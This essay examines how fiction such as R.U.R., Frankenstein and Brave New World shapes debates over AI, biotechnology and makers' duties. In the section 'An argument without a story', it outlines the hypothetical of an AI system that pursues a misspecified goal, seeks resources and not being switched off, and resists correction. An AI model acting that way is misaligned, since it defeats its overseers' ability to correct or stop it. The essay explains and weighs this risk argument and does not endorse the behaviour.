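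This seems right about jobs. A nurse would have little to fear from her hospital's new scheduling program if the hospital had promised to share the savings with her. Busman would also support Chiang's argument, but Domin fits it less well. When Alquist accuses the shareholders, Domin shouts, "To Hell with your dividends", and says that he never worked an hour for them. He wanted to free people from drudgery, but he still helped to destroy them. HAL flies on a government mission, and nobody ran the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme for profit. Even if a machine changed owners, people could still fear that it would not do what its makers intended.

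Chiang separately disputes the more dramatic version of that fear, an intelligence explosion in which programs would design better versions of themselves without end. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes his essay, which argues that the idea becomes less plausible as one examines its assumptions. This argument is about computers and does not depend on anything about capitalism.

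Another version of the argument concerns race. In the 2018 Royal Society report, Cave, Dihal and their co-authors observe that stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man with visibly Caucasian features, and they connect this with an old racist association between whiteness and intellect. They also suggest why people fear that a cleverer machine will rule them. Colonial powers justified their rule by claiming to be more intelligent than the people they governed, so their descendants may expect a superior intelligence to treat them the same way. Some of this language of rule already appears in *Frankenstein*. After Victor destroys the unfinished companion, the creature calls him a slave, declares himself the master and orders him to obey.

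The claim about pictures is easy to check, since an image search for AI turns up plenty of white plastic. The idea that a colonial past made people afraid of clever machines is more speculative. The report contrasts the Terminator, the usual image of AI in Britain, with Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat who plays the same part in Japan. But Japan also ruled colonies, in Korea and Taiwan, and claimed to be improving peoples it considered backward. If the explanation were right, the usual image of AI in Japan should be as frightening as the Terminator. Doraemon is also a children's character, so a fair comparison would be with a friendly robot from British children's television.

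### Opposite complaints about the same picture

Critics who agree that the stories mislead can still have opposite concerns. British newspapers often illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator's metal skull. One critic might object that readers will worry about killer robots and ignore the program that has just refused their neighbour a loan. Another might object that readers will dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

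Hermann made the first complaint in HIIG's *Terminator won't save us* (2018). Her example of a present harm is predictive policing in the United States, where programs learn from old police records and send officers back to the groups, mostly Black Americans, that the police had already treated as suspects. The Royal Society's list of neglected problems includes biased decisions, lost privacy and fragile digital infrastructure, all of which are harder to turn into a gripping story. Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, also start from the gap between killer robots and the realistic near future, and they led an analysis of almost 100 recent works in search of better material. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes furthest, tracing the idea that AI threatens human existence to fiction that people have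 taken literally.

People make this complaint for different reasons. Hermann wants regulation that protects minorities. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) called for more varied stories partly "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology", and warned that false fears could lead to rules that stifle innovation. People who want the public to be calmer about AI and people who want it to be angrier about loan decisions can therefore both object to the Terminator.

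Yudkowsky made the opposite complaint, that the danger is real and films make it hard to discuss. A person who starts from *The Matrix* pictures robot armies and a long struggle, and asks who would win rather than how many kinds of mind an engineer might build or how much depends on how the first ones start out. The film's sillier details also make the danger easy to dismiss. A human body gives out less energy than it takes in as food, so farming people for power makes no sense, and a listener who notices this may feel that he has refuted the danger as well as the plot.

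If the first complaint is right, people who have seen the films will be too afraid of rebellious machines, and if the second is right, they won't be afraid enough. Both could be true of different people. Hermann (2020), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction*, cites a German survey in which 76 per cent of respondents knew of the Terminator, but this doesn't show which complaint is right, because people can know the name without expecting to encounter such a machine. Only studies of what audiences believe could decide between the complaints.

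### An argument without a story

The argument for AI risk doesn't need a story, which is a problem for anyone who traces the fear of AI to fiction, whether to redirect it or to laugh at it. The basic argument is that developers train systems towards goals they can describe only roughly and check only in part, so a system may end up pursuing something slightly different from what they meant. A system that is good at planning will find that money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal. Developers are making their systems better at planning and giving them more to do. So at some point a system may resist correction, and people may be unable to stop it.

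This argument doesn't involve resentment, robot bodies or war. Each step could be wrong. Developers may learn to check goals well enough, or planning ability may level off, as Chiang's doubts about runaway improvement would suggest. But a critic needs evidence about machines to show that a step is wrong, and where people first met the idea doesn't matter much. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and a general who dismissed them for that reason in 1944 would have been proved wrong the next year.

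The Royal Society's claim that many fictional themes were "decades if not centuries" from reality has also proved partly wrong. In 2018, no computer could hold a conversation as fluently as HAL, but by 2023 millions of people were using one that could.

The argument doesn't establish which problem to work on first. A city councillor could accept every step of it and still decide to spend this year's budget on checking the police department's software. Hermann's complaint about distraction can still stand as a claim about priorities, which doesn't depend on where the fear came from.

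The reading of robots as workers needs a similar correction, because a story about labour can also be right about machines, depending on which part is applied to them. The Robots' hatred of their masters comes from human revolts, and that part would apply to a real machine only if it had something like resentment. Busman's explanation doesn't require machines to have feelings. The factory made too many Robots because customers kept ordering them, the customers ordered them because their competitors had, and governments armed the Robots for similar reasons. A company selling software agents or an army buying armed drones could go through the same steps.

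## Frankenstein: is the fault in making the creature or in abandoning it?

Victor Frankenstein tells Robert Walton his story as a warning about knowledge, while the creature tells his own as a complaint about neglect. People who cite the novel as a warning about technology usually side with one of them. Some things are better left unmade if Victor is right, but if the creature is right, a maker may go ahead provided he stays to look after what he has made.

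### Victor's warning

Walton is risking a ship and its crew to reach the North Pole when he takes Victor aboard. In the 1818 text, Victor hopes that Walton's search for knowledge will not prove "a serpent to sting you", as his own did. He later refuses to reveal how he gave life to dead matter, and says that a man who thinks his native town is the whole world is happier than one who reaches beyond his nature. Herlihy (2005), in *Time, Terror and the Technological Imagination*, opens her first chapter with this advice and describes Victor as a maker who "quickly loses control of the being he created". Levy Institute's *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction* takes from the novel the similar question of whether people can stop their technology from destroying them.

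Victor's secrecy supports this reading better than his advice does, because he was secretive before he knew how things would end. At thirteen he finds a book by Cornelius Agrippa, a Renaissance writer on magic. His father glances at the title page and calls it "sad trash". Victor keeps reading, hides the book from his father, and tells only his cousin Elizabeth, who must promise to say nothing. At Ingolstadt he works alone at the top of the house and neglects his letters home. He had probably guessed that the people he hid the project from would object to it.

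But Victor draws a different moral from the Agrippa episode. He says he might never have had the idea that ruined him if his father had explained that modern chemistry had replaced Agrippa's system. He is blaming careless teaching, which is close to the creature's own complaint.

When Shelley revised the novel in 1831, she made Victor's ruin seem more fated. He now says that destiny was too strong for him and had decreed his destruction, and he hears fate speaking in his chemistry professor's lecture, though in the 1818 text he already tells Walton that "nothing can alter my destiny". Shelley's new introduction says that any human attempt to mock the Creator's work would be supremely frightful. This is the book's most direct support for the view that the fault lies in making the creature. Yet in the same passage she imagines the maker rushing away and hoping that the thing, left to itself,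 will die.

Fate also makes Victor's story less useful as a warning. If his ruin was decreed, he couldn't have escaped it by staying ignorant, and Walton can't escape his own by listening to Victor. Victor also has an obvious motive for blaming destiny, because he has several deaths on his conscience. The 1818 preface, which Shelley later recalled was written by her husband Percy, cautions readers against assuming that the hero's opinions are the author's.

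Victor doesn't follow his own advice. When ice traps the ship and the sailors want to go home, he urges them to be "more than men" and press on. On his deathbed he tells Walton to avoid ambition, even in science, then adds that somebody else may succeed where he failed. Walton turns back, bitterly, because his crew insist on it. They could refuse to go on because they knew what he was attempting, but nobody in Ingolstadt knew about Victor's work, so nobody there could object to it.

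### Eighteen months without looking

Victor doesn't try to keep control of the creature at first, though Herlihy's phrase about losing control suggests that he did. When the creature first wakes, he comes to Victor's bed, grins, makes some sounds and stretches out a hand. Victor thinks the creature means to hold him there, and escapes. He returns the next day, finds the rooms empty and claps his hands for joy. In the roughly eighteen months before his brother William's murder, Victor falls ill, recovers and studies languages with his friend Henry Clerval, but he never goes looking for the creature. At the trial of Justine, the servant accused of the murder, he blames the deaths on his own "curiosity and lawless devices", but he doesn't tell the court what he knows because he expects people to think him mad.

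By his own account of the missing months, the creature is kind until people have repeatedly hurt him. Villagers drive him off with stones. He hides beside the De Lacey family's cottage, stops stealing their food once he realises they are poor, and gathers firewood for them at night. He has one friendly conversation, with the blind father, which ends when the son, Felix, comes home and beats him. He says he could have torn Felix apart but held back. Later he pulls a drowning girl out of a river, and the man with her shoots him.

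The creature's account may be self-serving, since he is trying to persuade Victor to make him a companion. Misery may explain why he strangles William in a rage when the boy struggles and names his family. It explains less well why he then frames Justine by slipping the portrait William was wearing into her dress. He says he learned how to do this from Felix's lessons about human laws. Someone who can plan that far ahead is responsible for some of what follows, however badly people have treated him.

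Strangers threw the stones at the creature, and they would still have been frightened of a man eight feet tall if Victor had stayed. But Victor made him that big because small parts were slowing the work down and he wanted to finish sooner. This is a fault in how he made the creature, and neither his warning nor the creature's complaint addresses it. A car company that fits weak brakes to meet a deadline is similarly at fault, even if it had every right to build cars and treats its injured customers well.

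### Latour's defence of monsters, and Hamilton's reply

The best-known argument for the creature's side is *Love Your Monsters*, by the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour (2012). He argued that Victor's real crime was abandoning the creature, and that people who call modified crops "frankenfoods" have forgotten this. He quoted the creature's line "misery made me a fiend" and compared technologies to children whose parents stop educating them halfway.

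Latour was writing mainly about the environment. He thought that modern people had expected technology to free them from nature, and that when pollution and climate change followed, many environmentalists wanted to retreat and leave nature alone. In his view, this repeated Victor's flight from the creature. He argued that unexpected consequences are normal and that whoever sets them off should keep dealing with them. He therefore took the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a danger before the science is settled, to mean that innovators must follow the consequences of their actions all the way through. He rejected the common reading of it as a rule of abstention.

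This is more demanding than the essay's title suggests. A manufacturer who accepted Latour's view would still be responsible for a chemical decades after selling it. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters* applies the idea to Elon Musk, who has called AI humanity's greatest existential threat and wants to settle other planets. On Latour's view, moving to Mars to escape a dangerous AI would be another way of abandoning the creature. Musk has since founded his own AI company, so by the same reasoning he is responsible for the AI it builds.

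The argument is weakest when it compares the creature to a child. The philosopher Adam Briggle also treats Victor as a parent in *Womb and Doom* (2018), whose subtitle calls Frankenstein "Mother and Maker". But a human baby is weaker than its parents for years, which gives them time to correct it and to find out what sort of person it is. The creature can overpower Victor from the first night. Parents also don't choose how strong their child will be, whereas Victor did.

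The Australian ethicist Clive Hamilton, replying to Latour in *Love Your Scapegoats*, pointed out that accepting unintended consequences doesn't undo them. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere and disturbs the climate for millennia, and being more relaxed about it "will not resurrect the dead". Latour had presented God as a model of a creator who stays committed to his creation. Hamilton answered that after the twentieth century one might just as reasonably suppose that God had fled in horror.

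Shelley's plot supports Hamilton on irreversible harm. Victor first feels that a creator has duties when the creature confronts him in the Alps, and he sees that he ought to make the creature happy before complaining of its wickedness. By then William and Justine are dead, and nothing Victor does for the creature can bring them back.

Hamilton also rewrote the story. In his version the chemistry professor, Waldman, makes the monster and uses it to gain power, while Victor is an anxious assistant who runs away, recovers and tries to put things right. The danger lies with the people a technology serves, and Hamilton thought it naive to smuggle a code of ethics into Waldman's laboratory. He wanted a pause, and then someone wiser in charge. This is a fair point about oil companies, his example, but his Victor is kinder than Shelley's, who tells a magistrate what he has done only after the creature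 has killed his brother, his friend and his wife.

### The unfinished companion

The creature asks for a female as ugly as himself and promises that they will leave for South America, where they will live on acorns and berries. Victor agrees, goes to a remote island in the Orkneys, and has nearly finished her when he stops to think about what might go wrong. It is the only time in the novel that he assesses a risk before taking it. He considers several possibilities:

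- She might be far more malignant than the creature, and enjoy killing for its own sake.
- The creature has promised to avoid people, but she has promised nothing, and might not keep an agreement made before she existed.
- The two might hate each other, or she might leave him, and he would be alone again and angrier than before.
- They might have children, whose descendants could endanger the whole human species.

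These are good questions, especially the second, because a maker can't bind a thinking being to a contract it never saw. Victor also asks whether he has any right to endanger every later generation for his own peace. Then he sees the creature watching through the window and, in a passion, tears apart the companion he is making for it. He reasoned before he acted, but it is hard to tell how much his reasoning influenced the act.

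Victor's omissions are more serious. He has no plan for what the creature will do if he refuses to make the companion, though it has already killed once and has threatened more. When the creature then promises to be with him on his wedding night, Victor assumes that he is the target and leaves Elizabeth alone in their room. He also never considers making a companion who can't have children, though he is assembling her body himself. That would have removed the gravest danger on his list and still kept his promise. And he treats the companion's mind only as a hazard, without considering that she might have her own reasons for wanting to live.

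Victor consults nobody about making the creature a companion. He could have asked Clerval, who is travelling with him in Scotland, or at least warned him. Elizabeth and his father know nothing about the plan. The creature murders Clerval and Elizabeth, and Victor's father dies of grief soon afterwards. Victor could also have talked to the creature, who was clearly willing to bargain, about how a couple might live safely.

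A defender of Victor can answer that the three deaths that followed his refusal to make a companion are few compared with the loss of the human species. About a billion people were alive at the time, so on a simple count of lives, even a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction would match those deaths. But this calculation compares refusing only with making a fertile companion. Victor had other options, and a comparison of only two can lead to the wrong choice even if the numbers are right.

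### Two creatures and four thousand years

In *Frankenstein and the Horrors of Competitive Exclusion* (2017), the Dartmouth anthropologist Nathaniel Dominy and the ecologist Justin Yeakel calculated the threat Victor feared from the creature's descendants. Competitive exclusion is the principle that two species living on the same limited resources can't coexist indefinitely if one has an advantage. Ecologists didn't formally define it until the twentieth century.

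Dominy and Yeakel used the Lotka-Volterra competition model, a standard pair of equations for two populations. In a simple form, with H for the number of humans and C for the number of creatures, it looks like this:

Growth of humans = r × H × (1 − (H + aC) / K)

Growth of creatures = s × C × (1 − (C + bH) / L)

Here r and s are the rates at which each population grows when it has plenty of room, and K and L are the largest populations the land can support. One creature takes up as much room as a humans, and one human takes up as much room as b creatures. Suppose, for illustration, that the land could feed a billion of either species, that a is 2 and that b is a half. A billion humans would still leave room for the creatures to increase. Once there were half a billion creatures, the human population could only shrink, and would eventually reach zero.

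For the actual calculation, Dominy and Yeakel used human populations from 1816 and estimated the creature's biology from the novel. He survives a gunshot wound, for example, which suggests a low death rate. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Find That Frankenstein’s Monster Could Have Wiped Out Humanity* reports that they had the creatures growing 1.5 times as fast as humans, and found that humans would die out in 4,188 years. Collins, in *Victor Frankenstein*, puts the extinction in the year 6006 if the couple stayed in Europe, and reports that it would come sooner if they went to South America, as the creature offers to do. With fewer people to compete with there, the creatures would fill the continent and then spread back.

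The Christian Science Monitor's *A female Frankenstein would lead to humanity's extinction, say scientists* reports that Europe's human population would probably have held off the creatures. Yeakel also reran the South American case for the newspaper with modern numbers. Starting from the Brazilian city of Manaus, with room for ten million people in the Amazon basin, the creatures would need about 4,460 years.

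The paper's abstract, which appears in Dartmouth's *Professor Dominy's new paper*, goes too far in calling Victor's decision prudent because it averted human extinction. That conclusion depends heavily on Dominy and Yeakel's assumption that creatures would harm humans by competing with them more than humans would harm creatures. In the illustration above, the humans lose whatever the growth rates are, and faster growth only makes them lose sooner. Marc Cadotte, an ecologist at the University of Toronto, told the Monitor that the two species might also have killed each other directly. He also called it a big assumption that beings made from corpses could have children.

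Over four thousand years, people would also presumably have noticed eight-foot creatures multiplying in the Amazon and acted to stop them. Dartmouth (2016) described the study as "merely a thought experiment". It is useful because it shows that Victor's worry was coherent and that a founding pair might be enough to bring about what he feared. It can't show that he chose well, because it doesn't consider the option of a sterile companion or the people who died when he refused.

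### How the creature learns

Shelley was unusually perceptive about how a made mind might learn. Nobody gives the creature rules. He learns to speak by listening through a gap in the wall while Felix teaches French to Safie, a visitor from Turkey, and he learns about property, war and poverty from the history book they use. Then he finds a bag containing Milton's *Paradise Lost*, a volume of Plutarch's *Lives* and a novel by Goethe. A language model, the kind of AI system behind current chatbots, also picks up most of what it knows about people from text written for somebody else. Its developers then train it further to behave as they want, whereas Victor abandoned the creature before teaching him how to behave.

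The creature reads *Paradise Lost* as a true history. He compares himself first with Adam and then increasingly with Satan, whose envy he recognises in himself when he watches the De Laceys. Yudkowsky's complaint about people who treat *The Matrix* as evidence would apply to the creature too. Researchers now ask whether AI systems can similarly take on a role from stories.

Other parts of the novel are poor guides to AI. Victor works alone, whereas a large model takes hundreds of people, a lot of money and warehouses full of chips. Strange and Wondrous, a newsletter by a historian of science, similarly objects to the myth of the lone genius because even a genius depends on other people and on circumstances. If one engineer at an AI company runs away in horror, the others can carry on. The more likely failure is that each of them assumes someone else is responsible for what they have made.

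The speed of the creature's education is also a misleading parallel with AI, because he is Victor's first attempt. He goes from babbling to reading Milton in about nine months, and developers now train models in months, but they had years of weaker systems to learn from. Victor didn't try to make a smaller, clumsier creature first. OpenAI released GPT-4 four years after GPT-2, a 2019 model whose text often lost coherence within a page.

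The novel's most important assumption is that the creature has a human inner life. Shelley gives him feelings as well as the words to describe them, and readers believe in his loneliness because he describes it so well. Victor warns Walton that the creature is eloquent and not to be trusted. The warning also has some force for language models, though not because they are wicked. A model trained on millions of human descriptions of loneliness could produce a moving one whether or not it felt anything, so its eloquence is little evidence either way.

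### What a maker owes

Near the end, Victor says that he was bound to secure his creature's happiness as far as he could, but that his duties to other people were greater because more happiness and misery were at stake. This is his clearest moral reasoning in the book, but it leaves out that he created the conflict himself. A maker takes on a duty to what he makes, so he should ask before he starts whether he can fulfil it without endangering everyone else. Victor was wrong to make a being he had no plan to care for, and would have been wrong even if the creature had died peacefully in the woods, so the fault doesn't lie in the making or the abandonment alone.

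Nobody knows whether current AI systems have interests that could create such a duty, but some developers have begun to act as though they might. In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a research programme on model welfare. That August it let some of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users in extreme cases. In November it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Its January 2026 document on Claude's intended character treats the model's moral status as an open question.

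These steps cost little, so they are worth taking under uncertainty but don't deserve much credit. Keeping the weights at least lets a company correct a mistake, whereas Victor couldn't undo his destruction of the companion. The interviews are harder to interpret, because the company asking about a model's preferences has already trained that model. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that developers shouldn't build systems that seem conscious, partly because people would start campaigning for the systems' rights. His advice resembles Victor's decision about the companion, except that it applies before anyone has started work. But following it avoids the duty only if systems that don't seem conscious really aren't.

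Guillermo del Toro's film *Frankenstein* (2025) sides firmly with the creature. The plot is mostly about bad fathers, although a poster with the line "Only monsters play god" suggests that the crime is making the creature. Victor's father beats him during his lessons. Victor chains the creature in a cellar, loses patience because the creature seems able to say only "Victor", and sets fire to the building with him inside. Victor doesn't quite act alone, since an arms dealer pays for the experiment. In an interview with the American broadcaster NPR in October 2025, del Toro said he would rather die than use generative AI. He also said that he was more concerned about "natural stupidity" than artificial intelligence, and that he wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of technology executives who create things without considering the consequences.

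At the end of the film, Victor asks the creature's forgiveness and receives it. Del Toro makes this easier by changing the crimes. William is a grown man, Justine does not appear, and Victor kills Elizabeth with a bullet he fired at the creature. In Shelley's novel, the creature strangles William, who is a child, and sends the innocent Justine to the gallows. Reconciling with Victor could not settle what either of them owes her.

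## Brave New World: did ethics fall behind, or was a bad ethic chosen?

Victor Frankenstein makes his creature before he thinks about his duties, whereas Mustapha Mond, the Controller in *Brave New World*, has thought about his technologies in advance. He can explain what each one is for, what people give up for it, and why he suppresses many others. This makes the novel an odd warning about technology outpacing ethics, since its most powerful character spends his working life preventing that.

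### Haldane's hopes and Russell's reply

Huxley joined an argument that a biochemist and a philosopher had started some years earlier. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, Haldane (1924) imagined a history essay written 150 years later by a rather stupid Cambridge undergraduate. Scientists produce the first child by ectogenesis, which Haldane used to mean gestation in an artificial environment (Pinteric, 2025, *The Idea of Ectogenesis in Daedalus; or Science and The Future*), in 1951. By 1968 France makes 60,000 such children a year, and by the student's day women in his country bear fewer than 30 per cent of its children. Only a small number of superior men and women become parents, so each generation produces more good music and fewer thieves than the last.

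Haldane also looked forward to new drugs for everyday use, like coffee and wine, and to a more direct way of controlling the passions than fasting and flagellation. Max Saunders, a professor of literature, believes Haldane thought ectogenesis could liberate women, according to Progress Educational Trust's *100 years of Daedalus*.

Haldane expected biological inventions to disgust people at first. He thought they tend to begin as perversions and end as rituals that nobody questions. Someone who had never heard of dairy farming, for example, would find it indecent to squeeze a fluid out of a cow and drink it. Haldane's contemporaries were used to this, but thought it slightly improper to milk a cow by electricity. This is a theory of moral lag, and Haldane came close to naming it when he wrote that the future is hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers". He thought morality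 should be what changes, and advised people not to take traditional morals too seriously.

But opinion can also move from acceptance to disgust. When Haldane spoke, several American states were sterilising people whom officials considered unfit, and many educated people approved of a practice that appalled their grandchildren. Someone who recoils from a new invention can't tell from Haldane's pattern whether later generations will accept it, as they did milk, or condemn it, as they did compulsory sterilisation.

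The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied within a year or so in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924). Long experience of statesmen had made him doubt that they would use science to make people happy, and he thought they would use it to strengthen whichever group was already dominant. He predicted that a government that won the right to sterilise imbeciles would in time treat opposition as proof of imbecility. He argued that scientists who favoured breeding better people forgot that officials would be in charge of it, and he suspected that officials would breed a population that was convenient to rulers and had no initiative. He also expected physiologists to learn to control emotion, perhaps by injection. The State could then give the children of the powerful a disposition to command and the children of workers a disposition to obey, and socialist speeches would have no effect on them.

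Russell did imagine a happier use, in which a secret society of physiologists would kidnap all the world's rulers on the same day and inject them with kindness. But the physiologists would have to inject themselves first. Otherwise, they would prefer to earn titles by injecting soldiers with ferocity. He concluded that science is "no substitute for virtue".

In *Brave New World*, officials like Russell's use many of Haldane's inventions. John's speech about freedom to the hospital workers has as little effect as Russell predicted, and the police calm the riot by spraying soma into the air. At the end John, who wants no direct method of controlling his passions, goes back to fasting and whipping himself. How much Huxley took from either book is harder to establish. His brother Julian, a biologist, was a close friend of Haldane's. But Huxley's first novel, *Crome Yellow*, came out in 1921,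 two years before Haldane gave his talk, and a character in it already predicts state incubators full of babies in bottles.

Huxley's other model was Henry Ford. The World State counts its years from the Model T, and Ford's memoir lies on a table in Mond's study, bound like a Bible. The Hatchery can split one egg into as many as 96 identical people, which its Director calls mass production applied to biology. Ford also tried to shape his workers' lives. From 1914 he roughly doubled their pay, to five dollars a day, and sent investigators to their homes to check that they lived soberly enough to qualify.

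### What Mond is defending

In his study after the riot, Mond admits almost everything John accuses him of. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the feelies, the films with added sensations that have replaced it. He thinks there quite probably is a God. But people are happy, he says, when they get what they want and never want what they can't get, and tragedy, religion and free enquiry all teach people to want more. He says that "happiness has got to be paid for", and he accepts the loss of all three in return for it.

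Mond applies the same reasoning to machines. The Inventions Office holds thousands of plans for saving labour, and he uses none of them. The State could make all its food in factories, but it keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer than factory production. It allows research only into the most immediate practical problems. Mond was a good physicist when he was young, and his superiors caught him doing unauthorised work. They let him choose between exile on an island, where he could continue his research, and a place on the Controllers' Council. He chose the Council, and he says he sometimes regrets giving up science.

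The World State reverses what Ogburn called cultural lag. It withholds technology until customs are ready for it, and will never release most of what it withholds. Technology did outrun ethics in the novel, but long before the story begins. Research was unrestricted until the Nine Years' War, when the anthrax bombs fell, and the survivors created the World State as a remedy. A reader who concludes from *Brave New World* that society should hold technology back until ethics has caught up therefore agrees with Mond.

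Mond knows the alternatives and makes the laws himself, so the only version of moral lag that could apply to him is the one in which people with power know better and choose otherwise. A manager who makes a subscription hard to cancel, for example, knows he is cheating his customers. This version would have to be changed to fit Mond, because he believes he is serving the people he governs and has given up the work he loved for their happiness. If something is wrong with his London, the fault is in the ethic he chose.

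Mond's defense of the caste system is circular, but John misses this because he argues mostly from Shakespeare. John asks why the Hatchery doesn't make everybody an Alpha, the cleverest caste. Mond replies that Alphas would go mad if they had to do the work of Epsilons, the lowest caste, so the State must breed people who are content with it. A few minutes later he says he won't let machines take over the dull work because the lower castes would be miserable without it. The State is breeding Epsilons to do the work and keeping the work to occupy the Epsilons, when it could stop breeding them and let machines do the work.

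Mond offers two experiments as evidence. The Controllers once settled Cyprus with 22,000 Alphas, who fought over the good jobs until 19,000 of them were dead and the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. In Ireland, the State cut the working day to four hours, which led only to unrest and more soma. Huxley invented both experiments, so they can't show how real people would behave, and they are weak evidence even within the story because the State had already made sure that both groups would fail at freedom. The Alphas had spent their childhoods learning to expect Alpha work, and the Irish had learned to hate being alone and had no books worth reading.

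When John says that the citizens are degraded, Mond asks what position they are degraded from. By the World State's standard, a cheerful consumer is perfect, and John's standard is only the one he was brought up with. Everyone, Mond says, lives inside some kind of bottle. He is partly right, so the citizens' contentment isn't evidence for either man's view, since they would be content with whatever life the Hatchery had prepared them for. But upbringings differ in whether they let people learn that other standards exist. Mond keeps the Bible and a shelf of philosophy in his safe and has decided for himself that happiness matters more. He doesn't offer that choice to anyone else in London, apart from a few misfits whom he sends to islands.

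### Huxley's second thoughts

Huxley wrote in a 1946 foreword that the novel had a serious defect because it gave John only two options, an insane life in London or a primitive one on the reservation. The idea that people must choose between insanity and lunacy had amused him in 1931. If he were writing the book again, he would add a community of exiles with small-scale economics and co-operative politics, where people used science for their own purposes instead of adapting themselves to it. Huxley therefore didn't share the view, which Mond presents and John accepts, that people must choose between drugged comfort and suffering.

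Huxley's foreword supports the view that the World State chose a bad ethic. He wrote that its rulers may not be sane but "are not madmen", and that they aim at stability. He also said that his theme was how science affects individual people, rather than the advance of science as such. But he thought moral lag helps such rulers come to power. In a society of mass production where most people own little, rapid technical change causes confusion, and governments respond by centralising power. He expected atomic energy to cause a great deal of confusion. On this account, people who can't keep up with technical change become willing to let someone like Mond run their lives.

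Huxley thought efficient rulers would abandon clubs and firing squads and work on making people love their servitude. This would take four things: better methods of suggestion, beginning in infancy; a science of human differences, to match each person to a job; a safer and more enjoyable substitute for alcohol; and, after generations of work, a reliable system of eugenics. He now thought all this might arrive by 2046, within one century instead of six.

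Some of Huxley's smaller predictions have failed. He expected that within a few years marriage licences would be sold like dog licences, valid for twelve months. He thought sleep-teaching was three or four generations away, but in the 1950s researchers who monitored sleepers' brain waves found that people remembered almost nothing played to them while they were properly asleep.

### Babies outside the body

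Robert Edwards, a Cambridge physiologist, reported in 1969 that he and his colleagues had fertilised human eggs in a dish. In 1971 he and a lawyer, David Sharpe, published an article in *Nature* on the social questions his work raised, and Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the research. In the same year Leon Kass, an American doctor who became a well-known critic of biotechnology, objected that nobody could find out whether the method was safe without experimenting on children who had not agreed to it. The ethical debate was therefore under way seven years before the first child, Louise Brown, was born in July 1978. It didn't produce agreement, and the birth of a healthy baby probably changed more minds than any of the articles. More than ten million people have now been born this way, and most of their neighbours see nothing strange in it, as Haldane would have expected.

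In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead a committee, whose 1984 report proposed a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days. At about that point the primitive streak appears, a faint line that marks where the body will form, and an embryo can no longer normally split into twins. Parliament didn't pass the law until 1990, twelve years after Louise Brown's birth. A faster Parliament would have passed a different law, which researchers and many infertile couples would have regretted, so the delay is not as plain a case of the pacing problem as it looks. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have stopped embryo research altogether, and it failed only because its opponents used up the time.

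The fourteen-day limit was well ahead of the science. For three decades nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much longer than a week. In 2016 two teams reached twelve or thirteen days and stopped because of the rule. Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the limit from its list of prohibited research and suggested that longer experiments might be allowed after special review. A cynic can say that the society gave up the limit once scientists were able to cross it, but British law still has it. Warnock's committee had wanted a definite line that the public could trust, and had never claimed that an embryo's moral status changes overnight.

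Ethical rules against gene-editing babies existed before the 2018 case that is often cited as science running ahead of ethics. A European convention forbade heritable changes to human genes in 1997. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to try them before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines also ruled them out. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, knew the rules and broke them. He announced that he had edited twin girls to resist HIV, a disease that their parents could have avoided passing on by established methods. According to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), he was imprisoned for three years. Chinese criminal law did lag behind the science. It had no offence that quite fitted, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally.

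Screening embryos is different because companies already sell it. For decades clinics have tested embryos for single-gene diseases. Since about 2019 some American companies have also added up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a future child's risk of diabetes, or even the child's intelligence. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that the top-scoring embryo would be about 2.5 IQ points above the average of its batch. Companies now claim larger gains. Philosophers were arguing about choosing the best embryo in 2001, long before anyone could try, so ethics again came first. But Britain permits embryo testing only for serious conditions on an approved list, while American companies can sell these predictions without federal approval. American law is behind, and customers are paying for predictions that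 nobody can check until the children grow up.

Editing embryos to make babies remains illegal in the United States. Since 2015, a clause in Congress's annual spending laws has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications. In this case the law is ahead of the technology, although Congress has to renew the clause every year. NPR visited a New York laboratory where Origin Genomics tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Cathy Tie, who runs the company, wants to spare future children from Huntington's disease, cystic fibrosis and Tay-Sachs. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, is doing similar work.

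Most couples who carry these diseases can already test several embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help the few who can't produce one. That is a small market for a new industry, so critics look closely at what else the technology might be used for. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 where about 100 people, including scientists, entrepreneurs and interested parents, discussed preventing disease and also making people smarter and stronger. The physicist Stephen Hsu told them that future historians would see the meeting as a moment when humans took control of their own evolution. The people there had heard the moral objections and disagreed with them.

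### Bostrom and Kass on what the bottles mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks people who cite *Brave New World* against human enhancement have misread it. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), he pointed out that the World State uses its technology to cripple people's minds and morals, which is the reverse of what advocates of enhancement want. The Hatchery starves Epsilon embryos of oxygen so that they will be stupid enough for their jobs. A couple who pay for a cleverer child want the opposite, and the state isn't forcing them to do it. Bostrom concluded that the way to avoid Huxley's future is to defend people's freedom to make these choices for themselves against anyone who would make them for everyone.

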